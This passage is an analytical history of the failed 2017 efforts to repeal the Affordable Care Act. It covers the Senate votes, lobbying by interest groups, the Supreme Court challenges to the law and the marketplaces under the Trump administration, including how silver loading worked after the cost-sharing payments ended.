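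Several senators said they would vote for skinny repeal only if they were assured it would not become law. At a press conference on July 27, McCain of Arizona, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin asked for a promise that the House would negotiate a different bill with the Senate. Graham called the skinny version "the dumbest thing in history". Ryan replied that the House was willing to negotiate, but he did not rule out passing the Senate's text unchanged. Graham and Johnson accepted this and voted yes. Shortly after midnight, McCain joined Collins, Murkowski and all 48 members of the Democratic caucus in voting no, and the bill failed 49–51.

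Graham and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana made a last attempt in September. Their bill would have turned the money for the Medicaid expansion and the marketplace subsidies into grants that states could spend on their own health programmes. CBO had too little time for a full estimate, but it expected the number of people with comprehensive insurance to fall by "millions". Republicans had to pass the bill by the end of the month, when their authority to use that year's reconciliation procedure ran out. McCain, Paul and Collins said they opposed it, and McConnell dropped it.

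### Why no replacement could unite the party

Donald Trump had promised plans that were "going to be much less expensive and much better". Prospect's *Obamacare* reports that Trump voters in focus groups expected lower premiums, smaller deductibles and broader coverage. The House's first bill would instead have raised premiums for a low-income person near retirement age by almost $13,000, about half of their income.

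Repeal was difficult in large part because the ACA's taxes helped pay for its subsidies, and Republicans wanted to repeal most of those taxes. CBO estimated that the March version of the House bill would cut spending by $1.2 trillion over ten years and revenue by $0.9 trillion. About three-quarters of the savings would therefore have gone to lower taxes, leaving much less money to help people buy insurance. In July, Senate leaders decided to keep two of the taxes on high earners. According to *CBO's Score of the Latest Senate Health Bill*, an analysis by the budget group CRFB, this raised more than enough to pay for the bill's new spending, which included more for opioid treatment. CBO's estimate of coverage losses hardly changed.

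Concessions to one wing of the party also risked votes in the other. For conservatives, the leaders added a proposal by Ted Cruz of Texas to let insurers sell plans that broke the ACA's rules as long as they also sold some that complied. Healthy people would have moved to the cheaper plans, leaving sick people to face rising prices in the regulated ones. For moderates, the leaders added a proposal by Rob Portman of Ohio with money for people who would lose Medicaid. The bill with both additions got 43 votes.

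States had conflicting interests too. Twenty of the 52 Republican senators came from states that had expanded Medicaid, and those states stood to lose large federal payments. Senators from other states could argue that their taxpayers were helping to fund an expansion their own states did not have. The Graham–Cassidy bill would have moved money from the expansion states to the rest, which attracted some senators but gave others a reason to oppose it.

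Reconciliation made agreement even harder because it let Republicans abolish the subsidies and penalties with fifty votes, but probably not the main insurance rules. Repealing only the subsidies and penalties would have recreated the conditions that made state insurance markets fail in the 1990s, which is why CBO's forecast for repeal without replacement was so bad. The split that Waddan and colleagues trace to the ACA's market-based design also hindered agreement. A moderate replacement would have used regulated private insurance and subsidies too, so it would have looked to conservatives like a cheaper ACA.

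### From a symbolic vote to a real one

The repeal bill that Obama vetoed in January 2016 had passed the Senate without much trouble. Senators knew it would not become law. Cruz had called another repeal vote in 2015 "an exercise in meaningless political theater", according to California Healthline's *Senate Rejects Highway Funding Bill Amendment To Repeal ACA*.

In July 2017 the Senate voted on nearly the same text, with a president ready to sign it. Of the seven Republicans who voted no, all except Collins had voted for the earlier version, Fortune (2017) reported. If those six had voted yes again, the bill would have passed with 51 votes.

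This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of people losing insurance changed votes. The bill had hardly changed, but this time it could become law. CBO had warned in January that such a repeal would leave 18 million more people uninsured within a year. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, one of the six, still wanted to repeal and replace the ACA. But in a statement that Gephardt Daily reported in part, he said Tennesseans would not be comfortable with cancelling people's insurance and trusting Congress to find a replacement within two years.

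The comparison has limits. Forty-five Republicans still voted yes, some perhaps because they expected the bill to fail. The six may not have wanted to keep the ACA, since most of them had supported the replacement bill the day before.

### Who lobbied, and for what

In *Healthcare Reform Repeal Efforts in the United States in 2017*, Hoornbeek, Lanese and colleagues (2018) tested whether interest groups defended the parts of the law that benefited them. They chose seven national associations from the medical provider, insurance and business sectors, which had often blocked health reform. They collected the groups' letters to Congress, testimony, policy briefs and press releases, and recorded each group's position on the ACA and its main provisions.

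The count came to 95 documents, but the number of separate documents is lower because a joint letter counts once for each group that signed it. The American Hospital Association produced 25, the American Medical Association 21, and the Federation of American Hospitals, which represents for-profit hospitals, 12. These three groups accounted for 61 percent of the total, and all of them opposed the repeal bills. Hospitals had a financial reason to do so. A study that the two hospital associations commissioned estimated that repeal would cost hospitals at least $165 billion in revenue. The insurers' association, America's Health Insurance Plans, produced 12 documents.

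Business groups were divided over repeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business supported it but produced only seven documents each, while Small Business Majority, a smaller and more liberal group, produced 11 against it. The Chamber had fought the law hard until 2014, when its president said the ACA was here to stay. In 2017 it joined insurers and hospitals in asking Congress to continue the cost-sharing payments.

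These patterns mostly fit the idea that a law creates its own defenders by paying them, but several do not:

- The two small-business groups faced the same provisions and took opposite sides. Small Business Majority did not even object to the employer mandate. Ideology seems to explain this better than money.
- The effect of the ACA on doctors' incomes was unclear, yet the American Medical Association was among its most active defenders.
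- Insurers rarely complained about the rules that cost them money, such as the minimum benefits. Hoornbeek and colleagues suggest that insurers saw these rules as part of the bargain that had brought them customers.
- The groups produced 81 of the documents while the House and Senate were considering the repeal bills, but only nine from October to December, when Congress removed the mandate's penalty and the administration stopped the cost-sharing payments. All nine were joint, so there may have been as few as two separate documents.

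The most important pattern for durability is that these groups mobilised against bills that threatened the whole law, but did much less in public when opponents removed a single part, even one that insurers and hospitals had said they wanted to keep.

The study can't show whether lobbying changed any votes, and it probably overstates insurers' commitment to the ACA because it counted opposition to any one repeal bill as support for the law. An association that wanted a better-funded replacement would therefore be counted the same as one that wanted no replacement. In January 2017 the insurers' association seemed to regard the end of the mandate as inevitable, and told Congress what could replace it. It campaigned to keep the mandate only later.

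Insurers objected to particular provisions of the repeal bills. They wanted to keep the Medicaid expansion, the mandate and the cost-sharing payments. CBPP's *New CBO Estimate*, an analysis by a think tank that opposed the bill, reports that insurers also warned that the Cruz proposal would destabilise the market. But the repeal bills also contained things insurers liked. The House bill would have abolished the annual fees they paid under the ACA and given states money that would largely go towards covering insurers' most expensive customers. Insurers might well have accepted repeal if the replacement had kept enough people insured.

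Other groups relied more on public pressure. AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, attacked the higher premiums for older buyers as an "age tax". Disability activists, many of whom depended on Medicaid for care at home, protested outside McConnell's office on the day the Senate bill came out, and police carried some of them away. Angry voters filled town-hall meetings and, as Garlick recalls, kept congressional phones ringing. Andy Slavitt, who had run the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency under Obama, told about 35,000 people around the country what repeal would do. The Nation's *How a Bureaucrat Helped Save the Affordable Care Act* credits the tour with helping to save the law, but nobody has shown that it changed a senator's vote. Some groups lobbied the other way, including a builders' association that urged senators to open debate, according to Associated Builders and Contractors'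 *Health Care Alert*.

Republican governors who had expanded Medicaid had unusual access to their senators, but even they had limited influence. In June, Brian Sandoval of Nevada stood beside Senator Dean Heller as Heller announced his opposition to the first version of the Senate bill. Heller voted against the replacement bill and against repeal without replacement. He then voted for skinny repeal and co-sponsored the Graham–Cassidy bill, although Sandoval opposed both.

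### Four explanations and how the votes fit them

If people covered by the ACA protected it, senators from states with more such people should have been more likely to vote against repeal. The Medicaid expansion allows a rough test.

| Senate vote | Republicans voting no, expansion states (of 20) | Republicans voting no, other states (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement bill, 43–57 | 4: Cotton, Heller, Murkowski, Paul | 5: Collins, Corker, Graham, Lee, Moran |
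| Repeal without replacement, 45–55 | 5: Capito, Heller, McCain, Murkowski, Portman | 2: Alexander, Collins |
| Skinny repeal, 49–51 | 2: McCain, Murkowski | 1: Collins |

As in the statistical model by Béland and colleagues, only the vote on repeal without replacement shows much difference, with 25 percent of expansion-state Republicans voting no, compared with 6 percent of other Republicans. Even on that vote, three-quarters of the expansion-state Republicans voted to end the expansion. Senators from the same state also disagreed, so the number of people covered in a state did not decide how its senators voted. Murkowski voted no all three times, while Dan Sullivan, Alaska's other senator, voted yes all three times. McCain and Jeff Flake, both of Arizona, took opposite sides on the last two votes.

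Skinny repeal is a poor test of this explanation because it did not touch the Medicaid expansion. McConnell had dropped the cuts to the expansion after failing to pass bills that included them. Beneficiaries may therefore have had their main effect earlier, by forcing the leaders to shrink the bill until 49 senators would support it. *Why Republicans will always struggle to repeal Obamacare* (2017) cites Paul Pierson's finding that large welfare programmes survived conservative governments even in countries whose parliaments could abolish them more easily. That suggests the difficulty of passing laws in Washington doesn't fully explain the Affordable Care Act's survival.

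Fear of voters probably mattered, in addition to concern for people on Medicaid. The political scientists Robert Shapiro and Greg Shaw argued on Good Authority in July 2017 that most of the ACA's provisions were popular even with Republicans, and that the threat of repeal had made people notice them. That month, only 23 percent of the public wanted to repeal and replace the law. But 217 House members and 49 senators voted for deeply unpopular bills, so public opinion only weakly constrained most Republicans in Congress.

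Industry lobbying looks less important to the final result. Hospitals, doctors and insurers opposed the bills, but more than nine in ten Republican senators still voted for skinny repeal. The industry's opposition may have helped the law survive by depriving Republicans of allies. Past health reforms had failed when these groups fought them, and in 2017 no major part of the health industry campaigned for repeal.

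Divisions among Republicans explain more of the record. The replacement bill lost votes from both moderates and conservatives, and no proposal to replace the ACA's coverage won fifty votes. Part of this division came from the ACA's benefits, since moderates worried about people losing insurance. But Lee and Paul opposed the replacement because it repealed too little, and they would have done so however few people the law had covered. Democratic unity also mattered, because one Democratic vote for skinny repeal would have let Pence break the tie, and senators such as Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota came from states that Trump had won easily.

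McCain's vote is the strongest evidence that repeal failed by chance, because few theories of how laws build support would have led anyone to expect him to be the deciding vote. Three days earlier he had voted for the replacement bill despite its cuts to Medicaid in Arizona, though that bill was certain to fall short of the sixty votes it needed. He said he was concerned about how Congress was making the law. The Hospitalist reported that on July 25 he criticised Democrats for passing the ACA without Republican support and his own party for trying to pass repeal without Democratic support. In September he opposed the Graham–Cassidy bill even though Arizona's Republican governor supported it.

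The size of the Republican majority was also partly luck. In November 2016 Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, won a New Hampshire Senate seat by about a thousand votes, defeating a Republican who had voted for repeal in 2015. With that seat, Republicans would have had 53 senators, and skinny repeal might have passed.

### How close the ACA came to repeal

The ACA survived by one vote in the narrow sense that skinny repeal would have passed the Senate if McCain had voted yes. The margin shows that the law's defenders were not strong enough to make the attempt hopeless.

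The Senate vote on the skinny bill does not show that the ACA was one vote from disappearing. If the House had accepted the bill, the country would have kept the Medicaid expansion, the tax credits and most of the insurance rules. Congress set the individual mandate's penalty to zero that December anyway, and the law kept operating. If the two chambers had negotiated a larger bill instead, Republicans would have faced the same disagreements and needed fifty Senate votes again. *Remember*, by Families USA, which campaigned against repeal, argues that the real replacement bill was never close to passing, since it got 43 votes.

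That argument goes a little too far. Senators knew that the replacement bill could not reach sixty votes, so voting no would not change the result, and McConnell might have won some of them back in a final negotiation. Passing the skinny bill would at least have allowed the process to continue, with the president and the House leadership pressing for a deal. The House bill had seemed to fail in March but passed six weeks later.

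Party leaders also help make votes close, because they change a bill until it seems likely to pass and then stop making concessions. A margin of one or two votes can therefore occur whether a law has many defenders or few, and it is weak evidence of how many other senators would have voted no if their votes had been needed.

The failure of repeal in 2017 did not protect the ACA's funding from later cuts either. In 2025 House Republicans passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would cut federal spending on Medicaid and the marketplaces. Relative to the size of the economy, the cuts would be about three-fifths to two-thirds as large as those in the 2017 bills, according to Brookings' *New CBO estimates show 2025 reconciliation bill would have impacts similar in*. Congress enacted a version of the bill that July. Republicans did not present it as a repeal of the ACA, and they did not have to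 agree on a replacement.

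## The lawsuits that tried to void the law

Republicans in Congress needed a replacement for the ACA that most of them could support, but people who sued to void the law needed only five Supreme Court votes and no replacement. Apart from insurers' suits for unpaid money, four cases could have ended the law or one of its main parts.

### The mandate and Medicaid in 2012

The law came closest to ending in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Twenty-six states, a small-business federation and several individuals argued that Congress had no power to make people buy insurance, and that Congress had coerced states into expanding Medicaid. A federal judge in Florida declared the whole law invalid, but an appeals court struck down only the requirement to buy insurance. The Supreme Court then took the case.

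The government relied mainly on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this argument because the power covers commercial activity, and a person who doesn't buy insurance is not engaged in any. Four other conservative justices agreed, which made a majority.

Roberts then considered Congress's power to tax. He held that judges must adopt a reading that makes a statute constitutional if one is fairly possible, and that they could read the mandate as a tax on going without insurance. The payment was low enough to leave people a real choice, the IRS collected it in the normal way, and someone who paid it had broken no law. The four liberal justices joined him on this point, so the mandate survived 5–4.

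The Medicaid expansion did worse. Under the law, a state that refused it could lose all its federal Medicaid money, which was worth over 10 percent of the average state's budget. Roberts called this "a gun to the head", and six other justices agreed that the threat was unconstitutional. Roberts and the four liberals kept the expansion but barred the government from taking existing Medicaid money from states that declined to expand.

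The four dissenters would have voided the entire law. Phillips and Hales conclude in *Postmortem on NFIB v. Sebelius* that the law survived by one justice's vote. Few people would have lost insurance if Roberts had voted the other way, because the credits and the Medicaid expansion were still eighteen months away.

### Whether one invalid part brings down the rest

A court that strikes down part of a law has to decide whether the rest stands, a question lawyers call severability. Under the test Roberts used for Medicaid, the rest stands unless it is "evident" that Congress would not have wanted it without the invalid part. The dissenters asked whether the remaining provisions would work as Congress intended, and whether Congress would have passed them on their own.

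Lawyers disagreed sharply about how much of the law should fall if the Court struck down the mandate. The challengers wanted the whole law to fall. The Court appointed an outside lawyer, Farr, to argue in *Brief for Court-Appointed Amicus Curiae Supporting Complete Severability* that everything else should stand. The Department of Justice argued that only guaranteed issue and community rating, the rules protecting sick buyers, should fall with the mandate.

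Two insurers' associations, America's Health Insurance Plans and Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, also told the Court that these rules could not stand without the mandate. They pointed out that Congress had called the mandate "essential" to the rules in the law itself. That finding helped the government argue that the mandate was part of regulating commerce, but it made the rules harder to save if that argument failed.

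The dissenters treated the law as a set of bargains. They cited economists who estimated that the mandate and the Medicaid expansion would each bring insurers about $350 billion over ten years. Together, these gains would roughly cover the $700 billion cost of the new rules and taxes. Hospitals had accepted more than $200 billion in payment cuts and expected fewer unpaid bills in return. Without the mandate and the expansion, the dissenters argued, both industries would bear costs that Congress had meant to offset.

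The dissenters would also have voided minor provisions, such as calorie counts on restaurant menus. Some of these had probably been included to win a legislator's support, and judges could not tell which would have passed alone. As evidence, the dissenters quoted Harry Reid's remark that nearly every senator had something in the bill. They thus treated the deals that got the ACA to sixty votes as a reason to strike down the whole law.

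The Court did not have to settle the question because the mandate survived as a tax. The insurance markets kept working after Congress removed the penalty, which counts against the dissenters' fears, at least about the mandate. With one more vote, the dissenters would have struck down the law, partly because of a risk that turned out to be manageable.

### The subsidies in 2015

The law offers tax credits to people who buy insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Thirty-four states had let the federal government run their exchanges, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allowed credits there as well. A group of Virginians argued that the law did not allow credits in their state, because its exchange was federal. The credits made insurance cheap enough that the Virginians no longer qualified for an exemption from the mandate.

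In *King v. Burwell* the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the challengers, 6–3. Roberts found the phrase ambiguous in context. If a state doesn't set up an exchange, the law requires the federal government to establish "such Exchange", which suggests that Congress saw the two kinds as equivalent. He chose the reading under which the insurance markets could work, because he thought it implausible that Congress had meant to destroy them.

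SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Supreme Court, estimated that at least 6.4 million people would have lost their insurance almost immediately if the Court had ruled the other way. Their subsidies averaged $272 a month, according to the magazine America. The loss could also have set off a death spiral in those states.

Roberts upheld the credits by deciding for himself what the law meant. He could have deferred to the IRS instead, because courts at the time often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. But the Trump administration could then have tried to end the credits in those thirty-four states by writing a new rule. At the hearing, Roberts's one substantive question was whether a later administration could change the interpretation if the Court deferred. Moncrieff (2015), in *King, Chevron, and the Age of Textualism*, considers that question crucial to his thinking.

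### What the drafting cost

Congress can usually correct a badly worded phrase. At the hearing, Justice Antonin Scalia suggested that it would do so here if a ruling against the government had disastrous results. Solicitor General Donald Verrilli, arguing for the government, replied, "This Congress, your honor?" WGBH's *Justices Roberts and Kennedy Hold Key Votes in Health Law Case* (2015) reported that the courtroom laughed. Republicans, who by then controlled both chambers, had promised a fix. But Modern Healthcare doubted that they could unite behind one, and they would probably have demanded changes to the law in return.

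Such a problem was more likely because the House and Senate never revised the ACA's main bill together. Democrats could probably have corrected the phrase in their second bill, since it concerned a tax credit. But they did not treat it as a problem at the time, and they lost control of the House in January 2011.

The ACA also lacked a general severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. The House's 2009 bill had one, but the Senate bill that became law did not. Courts don't treat a missing clause as decisive. Still, Roberts relied on an older clause in the Medicaid statute to save the expansion. A similar clause for the whole ACA would have helped its defenders in 2012 and 2021.

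Laws passed with votes from both parties also contain mistakes, but their sponsors have a better chance of getting a later Congress to correct them. Nobody lost a subsidy because of the disputed phrase, though it left the industry uncertain for months. Health stocks rose after the ruling, according to The Health Care Blog's *King vs Burwell Supreme Court Backs Federal Health Law Subsidy* (2015). The sponsors of a party-line AI safety law could include a severability clause and define its terms carefully, but they could not count on a later Congress to fix whatever they missed.

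### The mandate without a penalty in 2021

After Congress set the mandate's penalty to zero, Texas, other Republican-led states and two individuals sued. They argued that the mandate could no longer be a tax, because a penalty of zero raises no revenue, and was therefore unconstitutional. They also argued that the rest of the law had to be struck down with it.

A district judge agreed with all of this. The appeals court agreed about the mandate but told the judge to examine more carefully which other provisions depended on it. If the challengers had won completely, the tax credits, the Medicaid expansion and the insurance rules would have ended after seven years in operation.

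The Supreme Court dismissed *California v. Texas* 7–2 because the challengers lacked standing, the right to sue. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court could remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Dismisses Challenge to the Affordable Care Act* (2021) explains why neither the individuals nor the states that sued met this test. The individuals said the mandate made them pay for insurance they did not want, but the government could no longer penalise them for going without it. The states said the mandate raised their costs by pushing more people into Medicaid. The Court found little evidence of this and noted that people have other reasons to accept free or cheap medical care.

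Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch dissented. They argued that the states could sue because other parts of the ACA cost them money and could not be separated from the mandate, which both justices considered invalid. The majority declined to consider this theory because the parties had not properly raised it. The Court has therefore not decided whether the mandate is constitutional without a penalty, or which other parts of the law would be void if it is not. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling will make another such challenge difficult but does not rule one out.

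### Free preventive care in 2025

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* put less of the law at risk. The ACA requires most private plans to cover certain preventive services without charging the patient, including those that an expert panel called the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force rates highly. Christian-owned businesses and individuals in Texas objected to covering drugs that prevent HIV. They argued that the panel's members had so much power that they had to be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

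In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, 6–3. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the panel's members are lower-ranking officials whom the health secretary may appoint, because the secretary can remove them at will and block their recommendations before they bind insurers. If the challengers had won, insurers could have started charging for services the panel had recommended since 2010, such as lung cancer screening for smokers, but the subsidies and the Medicaid expansion would have continued.

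The Trump administration defended the panel in court, but the ruling confirmed how much power the administration had over it. A secretary who opposes the panel's work can replace its members, so the requirement could stay in force while covering fewer services.

### Whether the law's defenders influenced the rulings

Insurers defended the law more firmly as it aged. In 2012 their associations wanted the rules on sick customers struck down if the mandate was. In a parallel case about the subsidies, America's Health Insurance Plans (2014) sided with the government. In 2020 it supported the states defending the ACA, although the mandate no longer had a penalty. Hospital associations filed briefs defending the law in 2012, 2015 and 2020.

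These briefs show what the industry wanted, but there is little sign that they changed the outcome of any case. The 2012 dissenters cited the losses facing hospitals and insurers as grounds for striking down the whole law, so a court can treat an industry's dependence on a law as a reason either to uphold it or to strike it down.

The justices thought about disruption in *King*. Alito suggested at the hearing that the Court could delay a ruling against the government to give people time to adjust. SCOTUSblog's *Argument analysis* predicted that the justices' private discussion would centre on how much harm such a ruling would do. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, reports that by then about 7 million people had insurance through the federal exchange, and an estimated 87 percent of them received subsidies.

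But Alito and Scalia still voted to end the subsidies, as did Clarence Thomas. A critic of the decision wrote in the Cato Institute's *My King v. Burwell recap is up at SCOTUSblog* that all nine justices accepted that a death spiral was a risk but disagreed about whether it could change how they read the text. Anthony Kennedy, who voted with the majority, seemed at the hearing to be more concerned about federal pressure on states than about their residents, according to SCOTUSblog's *King v. Burwell updates* (2015). Roberts's argument also concerned what Congress had meant in 2010, so he could have made it before anyone received a subsidy, although having millions of people insured may have made it more persuasive.

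The law's margin in the three largest cases grew from 5–4 to 6–3 to 7–2, even as the Court became more conservative. That fits the idea that judges become less willing to void a law once people rely on it. But the cases raised different questions, and the 2021 challenge was legally weaker. Jonathan Adler, a law professor who had helped develop the argument in *King*, opposed the 2021 challenge. Justice Thomas voted to void the whole law in 2012 and joined the majority in 2021, but only in finding that the challengers lacked standing.

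Beneficiaries had a clearer role in defending the law in court, though which side a state took depended more on party than on Medicaid money. The Trump administration sided with Texas, so sixteen states and the District of Columbia joined the case to defend the ACA. An appeals court brief by America's Health Insurance Plans lists them, and all but North Carolina had expanded Medicaid by then. All sixteen states had Democratic attorneys general, however, and five other states that had expanded Medicaid (Arizona, Arkansas, Indiana, Louisiana and West Virginia) joined the suit to void the law.

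### An expansion that states could refuse

The 2012 ruling on Medicaid did more lasting damage to the law than any other case. The government had expected the expansion to increase federal Medicaid spending by about $100 billion a year, or nearly 40 percent. Roberts acknowledged that nobody knew how many states would accept the expansion. The dissenters warned that Congress had made no other provision for the poorest adults in states that refused, and that coverage gap did appear.

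The ruling probably also gave fewer senators a reason to defend the law in 2017. If the Medicaid expansion had been compulsory, repeal would have taken federal money from the states of all 52 Republican senators instead of just 20 of them.

Making the expansion voluntary had one political advantage. Roberts argued that when a state is free to refuse federal money, voters can fairly hold its officials responsible for taking it. A Republican governor who accepted the expansion had to justify that choice, and could not easily dismiss the programme later as something Washington had imposed. Béland and colleagues note that earlier scholars counted governors and state Medicaid directors among the law's supporters. If Washington had forced every state to expand, some of those governors might have fought the expansion for years.

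States that refused the expansion could also join later. The dissenters complained that taxpayers in those states would pay for the expansion elsewhere, but this also gave the states a reason to join. More did so over time, some after voters approved the expansion in referendums. In 2017 the law probably lost more from the ruling than it gained. Any gain from letting states choose came more slowly, as Republican-led states joined and their patients, hospitals and budgets came to depend on the money.

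## How the marketplaces survived hostile administration

A president who fails to repeal a law still administers it. From January 2017 the Trump administration controlled the website where most marketplace buyers signed up, the advertising for it, the length of the sign-up period and a monthly payment to insurers. Waddan and colleagues describe this approach as "death by a thousand cuts" and think it served Republicans better than their repeal bills did. The marketplaces still had almost as many customers in 2020 as in 2017, mainly because of the way the ACA pays its largest subsidy.

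### Advertising, enrolment help and rival plans

In August 2017 the administration cut the advertising budget for HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace website, from $100 million to $10 million. It also cut grants to "navigators", local groups that help people enrol, from about $63 million to $37 million, and a year later to $10 million. Officials called both programmes poor value, noting that sign-ups had fallen the previous winter although the advertising budget had doubled, and that navigators had enrolled less than one percent of buyers. Critics replied that the navigator figure left out people who got a navigator's advice and later signed up on their own. They also argued that sick people will find the website without advertising, but healthy people, whose premiums keep the market affordable, may not.

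The Trump administration cut the federal sign-up period from three months to 45 days. It said this would stop people from waiting until they were ill to buy insurance. The Obama administration had already scheduled the same change for the following year, so the cut is weak evidence of sabotage.

In August 2018 the administration allowed wider sale of short-term plans, which do not have to follow the ACA's rules, so insurers can turn away sick applicants and refuse to cover existing conditions. The Obama administration had limited these plans to less than three months. The new rule let them run for almost a year, with renewals for up to three years in total. Officials presented them as a cheaper choice for people who got no subsidy. Critics said they would draw healthy people out of the marketplaces and raise premiums for everyone else. Both claims are plausible, since the plans are cheap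 largely because they exclude people who need care. A second rule, on plans sold through business associations, had a similar aim, but a federal judge struck down most of it in March 2019.

### The end of the cost-sharing payments

In October 2017 the administration stopped reimbursing insurers for the cost-sharing reductions they must give silver-plan buyers with incomes up to two and a half times the poverty level. This alarmed insurers more than any other step it took. In 2016 the reimbursements cost $7 billion and helped 7 million people, according to Judge Vince Chhabria's order in *California v. Trump* (2017). The premium tax credits cost $32 billion that year and helped about 10 million.

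The two subsidies had a different legal basis for their funding. The Constitution forbids the government from spending money that Congress has not appropriated, even if another law requires the payment. The ACA amended a permanent appropriation for tax refunds to cover the tax credits, so that money is available every year without a vote. The ACA contained no such wording for the cost-sharing payments. The Obama administration asked Congress for the money, did not get it, and then decided that the tax-refund appropriation covered both subsidies. The House of Representatives sued in 2014. In 2016 a federal judge agreed with the House but let the payments continue during an appeal.

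The Trump administration kept making the cost-sharing payments to insurers for almost nine months. In *Payments to Issuers for Cost-Sharing Reductions (CSRs)* (2017), Eric Hargan, the acting health secretary, then ordered an immediate stop. He attached a legal opinion by Attorney General Jeff Sessions, who argued that the appropriation mentions the tax credits but not the cost-sharing payments. Sessions attributed any practical difficulties to Congress's choice not to fund the payments.

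The White House also called the payments a "bailout of insurance companies", the law firm King & Spalding reported. The next morning Trump wrote that Obamacare was "imploding" and that "Dems should call me to fix!", according to Alonso-Zaldivar of the Associated Press. Two months earlier, Dorn (2017), in *Congressional Budget Office Shows the Impact of Trump's CSR Sabotage*, had accused Trump of trying to wreck the marketplaces to force Democrats to negotiate.

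The administration had a credible legal argument for stopping the payments. One judge had already accepted it, and Judge Chhabria called the question close but thought the administration probably had the better case. But the administration had made the payments while Congress was debating repeal and stopped them soon after the last bill failed, and Trump openly treated the decision as a way to pressure Democrats. The evidence suggests that the administration had a sound legal reason and also wanted to damage the law.

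### How silver loading works

Insurers still had to give poorer customers lower deductibles, so they needed another source of money. State regulators had been working on the problem with insurers since early 2017. In most states they settled on silver loading, in which insurers add the whole cost of the unpaid reimbursements to the premiums of silver plans, the only plans with the lower deductibles. California, for example, ordered a 12.4 percent surcharge on silver plans alone, according to KFF Health News' *Federal Judge Denies Bid To Force Feds To Resume ACA Subsidies*.

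The tax credit is tied to the price of the benchmark silver plan, so it grows when silver premiums rise. Buyers can spend the larger credit on a plan from any tier. Bronze plans cover less of a customer's medical costs than silver plans, and gold plans cover more. Neither carries the surcharge, so both become cheaper for anyone who gets a credit.

The Congressional Budget Office published *The Effects of Terminating Payments for Cost-Sharing Reductions* (2017) two months before the payments stopped. It projects yearly prices in 2026 for a hypothetical single 40-year-old earning $34,100, or 225 percent of the poverty level.

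| | Payments continue | Payments end, with silver loading |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark silver premium | $6,500 | $8,200 |
| Buyer's capped contribution | $3,050 | $3,350 |
| Tax credit (premium minus contribution) | $3,450 | $4,850 |
| Bronze premium before the credit | $5,500 | $6,000 |
| Bronze plan, price to the buyer | $2,050 | $1,150 |
| Gold plan, price to the buyer | $4,900 | $3,050 |

The benchmark premium rises by $1,700, but the credit rises by only $1,400. The $300 gap arises because the law can raise buyers' contributions if total subsidies grow too large, and CBO thought loading made that more likely. The bronze premium rises a little because CBO expected insurers to make these plans slightly more generous, but the buyer still pays $900 less for bronze than before. After loading, a gold plan costs this buyer less than a silver one and covers more. A 64-year-old with the same income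 could pay no premium for a bronze plan.

Ending the cost-sharing payments cost the Treasury more than it saved. For a person at this income level, the payments would have been between $150 and $450 a year, depending on age, much less than the $1,400 increase in the tax credit. Many other buyers earned too much to qualify for cost-sharing reductions but still received larger tax credits. CBO estimated that over ten years the government would save $118 billion in cost-sharing payments and spend $365 billion more on tax credits. After accounting for other effects, such as higher tax revenue from people who left employer plans, the deficit would grow by $194 billion.

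### Who still paid more

Taxpayers bore most of the cost, but some buyers also paid more. CBO projected that a person earning $26,500 would pay $1,850 a year for a silver plan instead of $1,700, again because of the clause on contributions. Buyers with incomes above four times the poverty level got no credit, so they paid the full increase on a loaded silver plan. They could avoid it by choosing another tier or, as KFF Health News noted, by buying outside the marketplace at the standard rate.

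This escape depended on how each state let insurers raise premiums. Courthouse News reported that, by Chhabria's count, California and more than 40 other states had let insurers raise only silver premiums. Where regulators spread the cost across all tiers, unsubsidised buyers had no cheaper tier to switch to, and subsidised buyers gained less. Buyers also had to know to switch. Someone who qualified for only a small cost-sharing reduction and renewed the same silver plan out of habit would have missed the savings.

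California, 17 other states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the payments, and Chhabria refused to order this while the case continued. He thought an emergency order would be counterproductive, because regulators in almost all of these states had already responded in a way that gave millions of lower-income people better choices. California's own regulators had said so in a press release a few days before the state sued.

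### Enrolment, premiums and insurers from 2017 to 2020

The figures below combine federal counts of people who chose a plan during each sign-up period with KFF's averages for premiums and insurers.

| Year of coverage | People who chose a plan | Monthly benchmark premium at age 40 | Insurers per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 12.2 million | $359 | 4.3 |
| 2018 | 11.8 million | $481 | 3.5 |
| 2019 | 11.4 million | $478 | 4.0 |
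| 2020 | 11.4 million | $462 | 4.5 |

Sign-ups fell by about 7 percent over the period, but the number of people who had paid their first premium and had coverage in February rose from 10.3 million in 2017 to 10.7 million in 2020. The benchmark premium rose by a third in 2018 and then declined slightly. About half of all counties had only one marketplace insurer in 2018, but only about a quarter did by 2020. Insurers came back because the 2018 premiums turned out to be higher than they needed to be. That year was insurers' most profitable in this market since the ACA took effect.

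CBO had expected about 5 percent of people to live in areas with no marketplace insurer in 2018, but every county kept at least one. It correctly predicted that the market would soon recover. It also predicted that ending the cost-sharing payments would raise silver premiums by 20 percent. Premiums rose more than that, partly because insurers also doubted that the administration would enforce the mandate. Insurers set their 2018 prices with all these causes in mind, so the forecast can't be used to work out exactly how much each one contributed.

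The effect of the cuts to advertising and enrolment help is also hard to isolate. The federal cuts mainly affected states that used HealthCare.gov. States with their own marketplaces kept their advertising budgets, and several kept longer sign-up periods. Between 2017 and 2018, sign-ups fell from 9.2 million to 8.7 million on HealthCare.gov and stayed at about 3 million in the other states. That fits the critics' view that the cuts reduced enrolment, and suggests a loss of around 5 percent in the first year. But the states with their own marketplaces were mostly run by Democrats who supported the law, so they may have done better for other reasons. Cheaper bronze plans probably also attracted buyers everywhere, which made the loss look smaller.

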